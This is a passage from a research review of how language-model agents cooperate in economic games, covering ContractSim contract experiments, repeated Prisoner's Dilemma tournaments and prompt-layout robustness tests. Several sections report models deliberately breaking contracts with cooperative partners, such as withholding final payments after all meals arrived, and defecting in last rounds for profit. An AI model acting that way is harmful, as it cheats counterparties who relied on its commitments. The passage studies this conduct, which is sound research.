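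The effect may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. In the trust game, 66 per cent of Japanese second players chose the equal split with a human and 56 per cent with an AI agent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a human and 42 per cent with an AI agent. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

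In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich about its study, senior author Ophelia Deroy predicts that people will use a robot selfishly once they realise that it is "cooperative no matter what". The experiments did not test this directly, because the AI agents cooperated about as often as people do and had no chance to retaliate in single-round games. For repeated play, Karpus and colleagues point to earlier work in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, but only while the people believed that they were dealing with another person.

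### ContractSim

A contract gives an agent many more ways to cooperate or defect than a two-move game. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in plain language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer can pay in six of those weeks, starting with the first, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in the five weeks between. In some versions, prices change, ingredients spoil and orders arrive incomplete, but only the caterer sees this. The two can't renegotiate, and nobody enforces the contract.

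Sajja and colleagues define three rule-based agents that serve as partners and yardsticks:

- The unconditional complier does as well for itself as the contract allows and keeps complying even if its partner does not. As a customer, it makes every scheduled payment, less any deduction the contract permits.
- The exploiter is designed to do as well as possible against an unconditional complier. In practice it pays nothing as a customer and delivers nothing as a caterer.
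- The conditional complier keeps to the contract until its partner breaks it, then stops for good. This is grim trigger applied to a contract, so it is a conservative form of cooperation.

A customer starts with $200, and its score is the money it has left plus the value of the meals it received. When the caterer was an exploiter, the unconditional customer's final score averaged 54.6 and the conditional customer's averaged 143.7. Conditional compliance prevented about three fifths of the unconditional customer's loss.

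Conditional cooperation reduced the reward for exploitation but did not remove it. An exploiting caterer earned 145.4 from an unconditional customer and 56.3 from a conditional one, while an honest caterer earned about 49. The exploiter earned slightly more than the honest caterer even against a conditional customer because it could keep the first payment. In one sample contract, the customer owed $62 in week 1, although each of the five deliveries was worth $36. A smaller first payment would have protected the customer better than any rule for responding to a breach.

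### How the models treated cooperative partners

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. To separate keeping a contract from negotiating a good one, they had the agents carry out 180 contracts that the models had not negotiated. They instructed the models to maximise their own utility or profit. Of the 4,860 games, 3,240 paired a model with a rule-based partner, with every model playing both roles against each partner. The other 1,620 appear to be games between the rule-based agents.

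The table shows how often each model broke the contract before its partner had done so. The partner was always a conditional complier.

| Role | Agent | Games with an unprovoked breach | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | 344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 54 |
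| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 41 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 55 |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 3% | 49 |

No model was consistently the most cooperative. Claude broke the fewest contracts as a customer and the most as a caterer. GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 per cent of its contracts as a customer, but it typically made the earlier payments and withheld the last one, after all the meals had arrived. Before any breach by the caterer, it made 83 per cent of its payments, or about five in six.

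Breaches were often profitable. All three models scored higher than the conditional complier as customers, and Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol also did so as caterers. In one game, a Claude caterer delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs. It then stopped delivering because it judged that losing those payments would cost less than continuing.

The models kept breaking contracts at similar rates as the chance that a rational caterer could fulfil them rose from 55 to 95 per cent, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the pattern. The story around the contract seems to have mattered more. When Sajja and colleagues kept the game the same but changed the setting, Claude's rate of unprovoked breaches, averaged over both roles and all partners, rose from 32 per cent in catering to 44 per cent in hotel cleaning and 57 per cent in AI hosting. Gemini's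 stayed between 23 and 27 per cent.

The models broke contracts with unconditional compliers about as often as with conditional ones, which is unsurprising because the two behave identically until someone breaks the contract. But Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol each earned about 9 points more as caterers when the customer was an unconditional complier, which kept paying after a breach.

### How the models treated exploiters

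When their partner broke the contract first, most of the models withheld at least some of what they owed. They did so in 89.5 to 100 per cent of such games in which they still had obligations to meet, depending on the model and role.

They differed more in how quickly they responded to a breach. A caterer can see that the customer has missed the first payment before it buys any ingredients, so it can avoid any loss. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a caterer, but Gemini lost 11.4 on average and Claude 19.6. An unconditional complier lost 28.4, so Claude avoided less than a third of that loss. As a customer, Claude met 22 per cent of its remaining obligations after the caterer broke the contract, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other two models. Claude finished with 127.9, well above the unconditional complier's 54.6 but below the conditional complier's 143.7.

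Claude was therefore the easiest of the three to exploit, even though it often broke contracts with cooperative partners. Frequent unprovoked defection does not protect an agent from exploitation, so an agent that is easy to exploit is not necessarily trustworthy.

### What instructions changed

Sajja and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. One told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. Another told it that the game was repeated and that a breach might lose it future contracts with the same partner, although it still carried out only one contract. These instructions reduced unprovoked breaches from 16–90 per cent of games to 2.8–13.1 per cent. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect without the ban on breaches.

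The models lost much of their advantage when they broke fewer contracts. With both instructions, the customers' scores fell towards that of the conditional complier, which suggests that breaches had produced most of their extra gains. Gemini still scored higher than the conditional complier as a customer, but only because it continued to break some contracts. The caterers' scores fell well below the conditional complier's because, besides giving up the gains from defection, they were less skilled than the rule-based caterer at fulfilling a contract cheaply.

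A company that deploys such an agent would bear this loss itself, while much of the benefit would go to its partners. An instruction that the company can delete therefore gives those partners little protection. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will probably need real institutional incentives, because owners may otherwise encourage their agents to defect.

### The case for conditional cooperation

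In repeated dealings, conditional cooperation gives a partner a reason to cooperate that unconditional cooperation does not. Sajja and colleagues show that conditional cooperation can also be the best plan for a single contract, if the agent can commit to a plan and the partner knows the plan.

Suppose each side gets 3 points if both comply, 2 if they have no contract, and 1 if both defect. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The partner looks at the agent's plan and chooses the option that maximizes its own points.

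| Agent's plan | Partner's payoff if it refuses | If it complies | If it exploits | Partner's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2 | 0 | 1 | Refuse | 2 |
| Comply unconditionally | 2 | 3 | 5 | Exploit | 0 |
| Comply conditionally | 2 | 3 | 1 | Comply | 3 |

Signing an agreement and complying with it is a partner's best choice only if the agent's own compliance is conditional. The partner gains nothing by signing with a known exploiter, and it does better by exploiting an agent that complies unconditionally.

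The argument depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the agent keeps to its plan even after the partner has complied, when breaking the contract would raise its own payoff from 3 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol usually broke its plan at this point by withholding the last payment. The second is that retaliation leaves an exploiter worse off than compliance would. In the catering contracts, exploiters were better off on average, earning 56.3 from a conditional customer, while an honest caterer earned about 49. A breach near the end of a contract is even harder to punish because there is little left to withhold.

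### Honest failures

The main objection to conditional cooperation is that an agent may punish a partner that meant to cooperate. A ContractSim customer sees only what arrives, so it can't tell whether a caterer kept the money or ran out of tomatoes. A conditional complier ends the contract in either case unless a clause excuses the shortfall.

A substantial minority of the models' breaches as caterers were planning failures, in which the caterer intended to comply but lacked the money or ingredients, or did something other than what it had planned. Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify each caterer's first unprovoked breach based on the reasoning behind it.

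| Caterer | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 14 | 8 |

Overall, 51 of the 148 breaches were not deliberate. For Gemini, 21 of 29 were not, so a customer that treated each of its breaches as a betrayal would usually have been wrong. The classification is preliminary because one model made it in a single pass and could have accepted a convenient excuse as true. Customers' own breaches were more often deliberate, at about 94 per cent averaged across the models, and none was a planning failure.

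A customer may still be right to stop paying a caterer that fails despite trying to comply, if the caterer is likely to fail again. The objection is strongest when the failure is a one-off and the remaining deliveries would have been worth having. The experiment contains few clear examples, because the rule-based caterer that always tried to comply failed in only 3 per cent of games. That figure may be partly luck, since all the main games used the same random seed and the researchers had designed many of the contracts to be hard to fulfil.

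An agent can reduce this problem without cooperating unconditionally. Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random, but a contract can specify in advance which failures to forgive. Some ContractSim contracts let the caterer make up a small shortfall in the next delivery, but treat two shortfalls in a row as a breach. Others let the customer deduct the value of missing meals from its next payment. These clauses allow for an isolated accident while limiting what a dishonest caterer can gain.

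When the models negotiated their own contracts, they reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but they included none of these forgiving clauses unless the prompt encouraged them to. With that encouragement they added more clauses, but this did little to improve the caterer's chance of fulfilling the contract. In the contracts that the researchers wrote, the models continued to defect deliberately on cooperative partners even when several such clauses were in place.

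## Cooperation when it can no longer be punished or rewarded

The threat of retaliation deters a partner only while rounds remain. In the last round of a game with an announced length, or in a one-shot game, an agent can defect without losing anything later. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it withheld final payments in ContractSim. Other models keep cooperating to the end, which is some evidence of why they cooperated earlier.

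### Two reasons to cooperate

An agent cooperates strategically if it does so to earn more points later. If it also gives cooperation weight beyond the points it earns, it values cooperation. Agents of either kind can make identical moves in the middle of a game. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, an agent that cares only about its own points does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, for 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. An agent that values cooperation enough cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30.

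Whether an agent cooperates in the last round depends on what it values and what it expects its partner to do. Suppose it adds *w* times its partner's points to its own. If it expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates when *w* is at least two thirds. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so it cooperates when *w* is at least one quarter. This altruist cooperates more readily with a defector because giving up 1 point then brings the partner 4 more. An agent that values returning favours would cooperate in the last round only with a partner that had treated it well. A last-round cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the partner played earlier.

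An agent may also cooperate in a last round or one-off game because it misread the rules, cooperates out of habit, or believes that the other player reasons as it does. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if they inferred that the stranger's choices were correlated with their own. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *c*, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects 3*c* points from cooperating and 5 − 4*c* from defecting. Even a selfish agent that reasons this way would therefore cooperate when *c* is above five sevenths. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's.

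### How a selfish player can build a reputation

Kreps and colleagues showed that a little doubt about whether the other player is selfish can sustain cooperation for most of a finitely repeated game.

In a simplified version, suppose *n* rounds remain and you think your partner plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise defects in every round. You could defect throughout, or you could cooperate now and, if your partner cooperates too, keep cooperating until the last round and defect there.

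- Against grim trigger, defecting throughout earns 5 + (*n* − 1) points, while cooperating until the last round earns 3(*n* − 1) + 5. Cooperating gains 2(*n* − 1).
- Against a constant defector, cooperating once loses 1 point.

Cooperating is therefore the better plan if *p* is at least 1 / (2*n* − 1).

| Rounds left | Chance of grim trigger needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
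| 1 | No chance is high enough |

Your willingness to cooperate changes what a selfish partner should do. If it defects in round 1, it reveals that it is selfish and earns 5 points followed by nine rounds of 1, for a total of 14. If it imitates grim trigger instead, it earns 3 points a round until it stops. It therefore has a reason to build a reputation for conditional cooperation, which makes cooperating safer for you. That reputation loses value as the end approaches and has none in the last round, so purely strategic players should cooperate early, become less reliable near the end and always defect in the last round.

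### Cooperation rates across 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, recording 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, but Affonso found that their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

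The table shows the nine models for which Affonso printed rates round by round. All figures are percentages of moves that were cooperative.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
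| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they responded to the partner's previous move. The Claude models count as strict reciprocators, the Gemini 3 family as grudge-holders, and GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as unconditional defectors. Llama 3.3 70B fits none of these types, because it cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent).

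Reciprocators and grudge-holders are hard to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.5 after about 7 of 172, a difference that could easily be chance. A low rate of cooperation right after a defection also doesn't show that a model holds a grudge, since tit for tat never cooperates at that point.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less often than Claude after a partner had cooperated, partly because it always defected in the last round. If its partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as in other rounds, its rate of returning cooperation before the last round was about 87 per cent, not far below Claude's.

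Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. All six faced the same range of opponents, so the comparison is fair. The trends were less clear among larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

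The defection rate rose from about 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, which is slightly less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### What happened in round 10

Three of the four leading Claude models cooperated in about 57 per cent of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Affonso reports that people usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of them. He concludes that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and that the Gemini models build a reputation and then exploit it, as Kreps and colleagues would predict.

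The Gemini result is strong evidence of strategic cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of games in round 9 and in none of 61 games in round 10, and only the approaching end explains such a sudden drop. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also shifted from frequent mentions of trust and reputation to discussion of strategy and defection.

Claude's 57 per cent is harder to interpret because it combines results against friendly and hostile opponents. The leading models played fixed strategies, including always defect and a random player, rather than each other. Even tit for tat, which treats the last round like any other, would cooperate in round 10 with only about two thirds of the 13 strategies that Affonso used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would be retaliating against the rest. A model could therefore score 57 per cent while cooperating to the end with nearly every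 partner that had treated it well.

The change in cooperation from round 9 to round 10, the last round, is more informative than the level of cooperation. The change was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation fell by 8 points for Opus 4.5 and by 29 points for Sonnet 4.5, which lost almost half of its cooperation. Some versions of Claude therefore cooperate to the end, but Sonnet 4.5 does so only partly.

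Differences between opponents also distort the overall ranking. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as the fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round before 72 per cent of its moves, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates but its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, its cooperation after round 1 would have risen from about 37 to 51 per cent, closing nearly half of its gap with Opus. However, the models cause part of the difference in partners themselves, because tit for tat defects after a model defects.

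Having only one game per pairing matters less for the last-round result. Opus 4.6's 56.9 per cent is 41 of 72 games, and the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way, far too small to explain the gap with Gemini.

It is unclear whether Claude chose to cooperate in round 10 or failed to see that defecting scored higher. Affonso acknowledges that the models may not have applied backward induction. But to defect in round 10, a model only has to notice that no round follows and that defecting scores higher whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The prompt stated the round number and the length of the game. The Claude models' reasoning in the last round also referred to fairness and mutual benefit, which makes an oversight less likely, although a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice.

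Another possible explanation is that nobody told Claude to try to score points. Affonso says the prompt covered the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the player's role, but didn't mention a goal. Without one, Claude may have aimed for a good result for both players. If so, it did value cooperation, but perhaps only as a default that a user's instruction could replace.

### Models told to maximise their own points

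Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave six models an explicit goal, to maximise their own total points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played each other in every combination, three times each, in four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game with three players;
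- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and the one who names the lower number gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

In one-off games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The models' reasoning contained almost nothing about trust or the common good.

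Cooperation recovered when the same partners met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. The next table scales earnings so that players get 0 per cent if all defect and 100 per cent if all cooperate. The second column gives the continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain full cooperation, calculated as in the first section.

| Game | Continuation probability needed | One-off | Same partners | Changing partners | Same partners, after selection |
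|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 10% | 77% | 41% | 98% |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 3% | 33% | 17% | 99% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.25 | 6% | 36% | 4% | 100% |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 9% | 89% | 67% | 100% |

Selfish players could have sustained full cooperation in all four games. Yet the models did best in the trust game, where cooperation requires the longest future interaction, and poorly in the Traveler's Dilemma, where it requires the shortest. Incentives alone do not explain this order. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, so they were not "nice" in Axelrod's sense of never defecting first. Early defections can set off retaliation that lasts for the rest of the game.

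Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round, even though each model could see its new partner's recent record. Averaged over the four games, the models obtained 59 per cent of the possible gain with fixed partners and 32 per cent with changing ones. When Tewolde and colleagues also showed the models the records of each partner's earlier partners, the figure fell to 23 per cent. In theory, these extra records should help, because they can show whether a past defection was a justified punishment. But the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so they were not using reputations as the theory requires.

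The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection, which starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that score best against the current mix. Selection reduced the already low cooperation in one-off games, where the average fell from 7 to 2 per cent of the possible gain, but with repeated play the average rose from 59 to 99 per cent. As in Axelrod's simulated tournaments, players that defected early ran out of partners to exploit.

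The simulation shows which existing models would spread if users picked them by score. The models did not learn or change, and nobody introduced a new one designed to exploit the winners. With only three games per pairing, chance may also have affected which model took over.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested two ways of making cooperation worthwhile without future rounds. In the first, players could delegate their move to a mediator with a published rule, for example to cooperate if both players delegate and otherwise to defect. In the second, they could sign a contract that attached payments to moves. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract that makes a defector give the other player 2 points makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The models had to propose these arrangements and vote on them. They achieved 70 per cent of the possible gain with mediators and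 80 per cent with contracts, and both figures reached practically 100 per cent after selection. These contracts were enforced automatically, unlike those in ContractSim.

Most of the cooperation in the study looks strategic, because it nearly vanished when it could not raise a model's own payoff and returned when it could. Under the arrangements that supported cooperation, the reasons models gave most often were their own payoff and the other player's best response.

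### Why the two studies seem to disagree about Claude

Affonso found that Claude models cooperated in the last round, while Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude defected in one-off games. The findings conflict less when each model version is considered separately. Sonnet 4.5 is the only Claude model in both studies, and its cooperation fell sharply in Affonso's last round. Tewolde and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, whose cooperation did not drop in that round. When the same partners met repeatedly, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated a good deal in both studies.

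The instructions are probably the main cause of the remaining gap. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in neutral terms and asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time in the first round and after mutual cooperation. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", it defected every time in both situations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also switched to defection in the first round, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B continued to cooperate.

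The sentence even led Claude Sonnet 4 to defect in a game of several rounds, where steady cooperation could have earned more. Sonnet 4.5 received a similar instruction in *CoopEval* and still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible reason is that Tewolde and colleagues had it reason step by step, whereas Pal and colleagues allowed only a single-letter answer. The models are also different versions, so this explanation is uncertain.

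Game length and opponents matter too. By round 10 of Affonso's game, Claude had played nine rounds with its partner and could return a favour, which is impossible in a one-off game. Most of Affonso's fixed strategies rewarded cooperation, while the opponents in *CoopEval* were other models with the same selfish goal, so Claude had good reason to expect them to defect. An agent that values reciprocity, rather than cooperation with anyone, could cooperate in the first setting and defect in the second without being inconsistent.

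Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same payoffs with and without the instruction to maximise points, both in one-off games and in the last round with a partner that has always cooperated. If Claude stopped cooperating in both settings when told to maximise points, its cooperation would be a default that users can switch off. If it still cooperated in the last round but not in one-off games, a wish to return favours would be the better explanation. None of the three studies included this comparison.

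### Whether the chance of another round matters

A strategic cooperator should also cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, which provides a second test that does not depend on a single final move. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the probability of continuation as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, and reports earlier findings that it hardly affects cooperation by language models.

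Pal and colleagues told five models that each round had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of being the last. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated in the first round.

| Model | 1% chance of ending | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
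| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro became clearly more reluctant to start. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 when the game was likely to be long, but only 9 times when it was likely to be short.

However, always cooperating in the first round isn't necessarily a mistake. At these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as the continuation probability is at least one half, and Pal and colleagues never went below that. Llama's answers amounted to grim trigger at almost every setting, so its first move didn't need to change. A continuation probability of 25 per cent would have been a better test, because no selfish player should cooperate at that level.

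Claude Sonnet 4 did have a reason to change its strategy as games became shorter, because exploiting it became more profitable, but it did not adapt. It cooperated in every situation except straight after its partner had exploited it. A constant defector would therefore alternate between 5 points and 1 point, as Claude punished one defection and then cooperated again. In a very long game this averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. In a short game the early 5 counts for more. With a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the defector would expect 31.1 points, against 30 for cooperating. With a 50 per cent chance, it would expect 7.3 against 6, an advantage of 22 per cent.

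*CoopEval* also found that the continuation probability had little effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it compared only 70, 80 and 90 per cent, all well above the 50 per cent needed to sustain cooperation. With changing partners, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what strategic reasoning predicts.

Google's models seem to take the game's horizon into account more than most models do. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a 2025 study by researchers at King's College London and Oxford, in which models played tournaments and every prompt included the chance that the game would end. Gemini models almost always mentioned the remaining rounds when they explained a choice, while OpenAI's models largely ignored them, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While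 ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative Researchers Say*. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to Pal and colleagues and the Gemini 3 models' defection in the last round in Affonso's study.

But the contrast between companies does not hold for every model. Pal and colleagues also had their five models play each other for exactly ten rounds. In every game, GPT-5 cooperated in the first nine rounds and defected in the last. The other four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, cooperated in every round. No model had faced a hostile opponent before the last round, so hostile opponents cannot have affected the result as they did in Affonso's study.

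Another experiment by Pal and colleagues suggests that at least three of these four models cooperated out of habit rather than because they valued cooperation. The team changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both earned 10 points, while defecting on a cooperator earned 20 and left the cooperator with nothing. Cooperation then has no joint benefit, and defecting earns 10 points more in every round whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8 for GPT-5. Neither an expected return nor concern for the joint result explains that choice. The models had to answer with one letter, and the settings made their answers nearly deterministic, so the 50 trials are closer to one repeated answer than to 50 separate decisions.

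## Whether these patterns are stable dispositions

The results so far come from particular prompts, payoffs and opponents, but calling a model nice, conservative or cooperative implies that it would behave similarly in untested cases. The evidence from 2026 supports such claims only within narrow limits, because several models changed their play drastically when researchers altered a detail that did not affect the incentives.

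### What a disposition is

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a disposition as a stable property of a system that consists in what it would do under given conditions. Their standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if struck hard enough. Fragility comes in degrees, and its causal basis is the glass and the blow together. Researchers can measure it by varying the force of the blow, without knowing why the glass breaks.

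They divide the dispositions of AI systems into capabilities, which show in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, and propensities, which show in how it changes with incentives. Niceness is a propensity. Their method has three steps, which look like this for the claim "this model is nice":

1. Propose which features of the situation cause the behaviour. A first defection should become more likely as the temptation grows, as the end of the game approaches, and as retaliation by the partner becomes less likely.
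2. Measure those features independently of the model's behaviour. The experimenter can set the payoffs, the continuation probability and the partner's rule. Defining a strong temptation as one that makes the model defect would be circular.
3. Vary the features one at a time and record how often the model defects before anyone else has.

The result is a curve instead of a single score. Suppose one model never defects first as long as the chance of another round is at least 10 per cent, while another starts defecting first when that chance falls below 60 per cent. Both get a perfect score in an experiment with a continuation probability of 90 per cent, so that experiment can't distinguish them.

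Researchers also need to vary features that should not matter, such as the layout of the prompt. A model that is nice only when its instructions are in prose and the payoffs are whole numbers may still have a disposition, since any disposition holds only under some conditions. But such a narrow disposition is of little use for predicting how an agent will treat suppliers.

Games between two copies of a model are a simple test of whether it is nice. Two nice agents always cooperate with each other, so any cooperation rate below 100 per cent means that at least one copy defected first.

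### The same persona in three layouts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four models a persona with instructions to maximise long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stay competitive. They wrote the persona as a prose paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Two copies with the same layout then played ten rounds at the usual payoffs, with 30 games per layout.

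GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds with the prose version, 97 per cent with the table and 23 per cent with the bullet list. In further tests, the team kept the prose persona and changed either the wording of the game (standard, moral or risk-related) or the format of the history. The next table gives the changes in cooperation in percentage points, and its last two columns show the largest difference between any two versions.

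| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Wording of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 | 9 | 1 |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's figure is statistically significant, and Gemini's 9 points for wording could also be chance.

The three layouts do not use identical wording. The bullet list and the table include the instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", while the prose refers to competitiveness only in passing. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because the table shares the bullet list's wording but produced almost as much cooperation as the prose. The program also counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would look less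 cooperative.

Play between copies of an agent can magnify a small difference in its behaviour. Suppose an agent plays grim trigger but also defects without provocation in 1 per cent of rounds. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 99 per cent of the time with a partner that always cooperates and about 91 per cent of the time with a copy of itself. If its unprovoked defections rise to 10 per cent of rounds, these figures fall to 90 and about 45 per cent. Cooperation drops by 9 points with the partner that always cooperates and by about 46 with the copy, because a single unprovoked defection ends cooperation between copies.

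The experiment showed a similar pattern. Replacing prose with bullets changed the cooperation of GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini by an average of 27, 32 and 7 points against four fixed opponents, much less than in games between copies of the same model. But when the table replaced the prose, GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by an average of 59 points against the fixed opponents and barely changed in games between copies.

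*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team on the same experiments, gives a more extreme example. When its partner always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and defected in practically every round with the table. Yet when two copies of the model played each other with the table, they cooperated almost throughout. An agent cannot tell in round 1 which kind of partner it faces, so the two set-ups probably differed in something besides the partner, such as the wording of the prompt. If so, comparing them does not isolate the effect of interaction.

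In the earlier paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. An exploratory result needs modest checks, an explanation of why agents cooperate needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. Their reply to the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to its design is that other fields have developed standard ways of handling that sensitivity. The claim "GPT-5.2 is nice" does not meet their standard, at least for agents with a competitive persona. The experiments do not show how stable the models' behaviour is without that persona.

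### Payoff size and language

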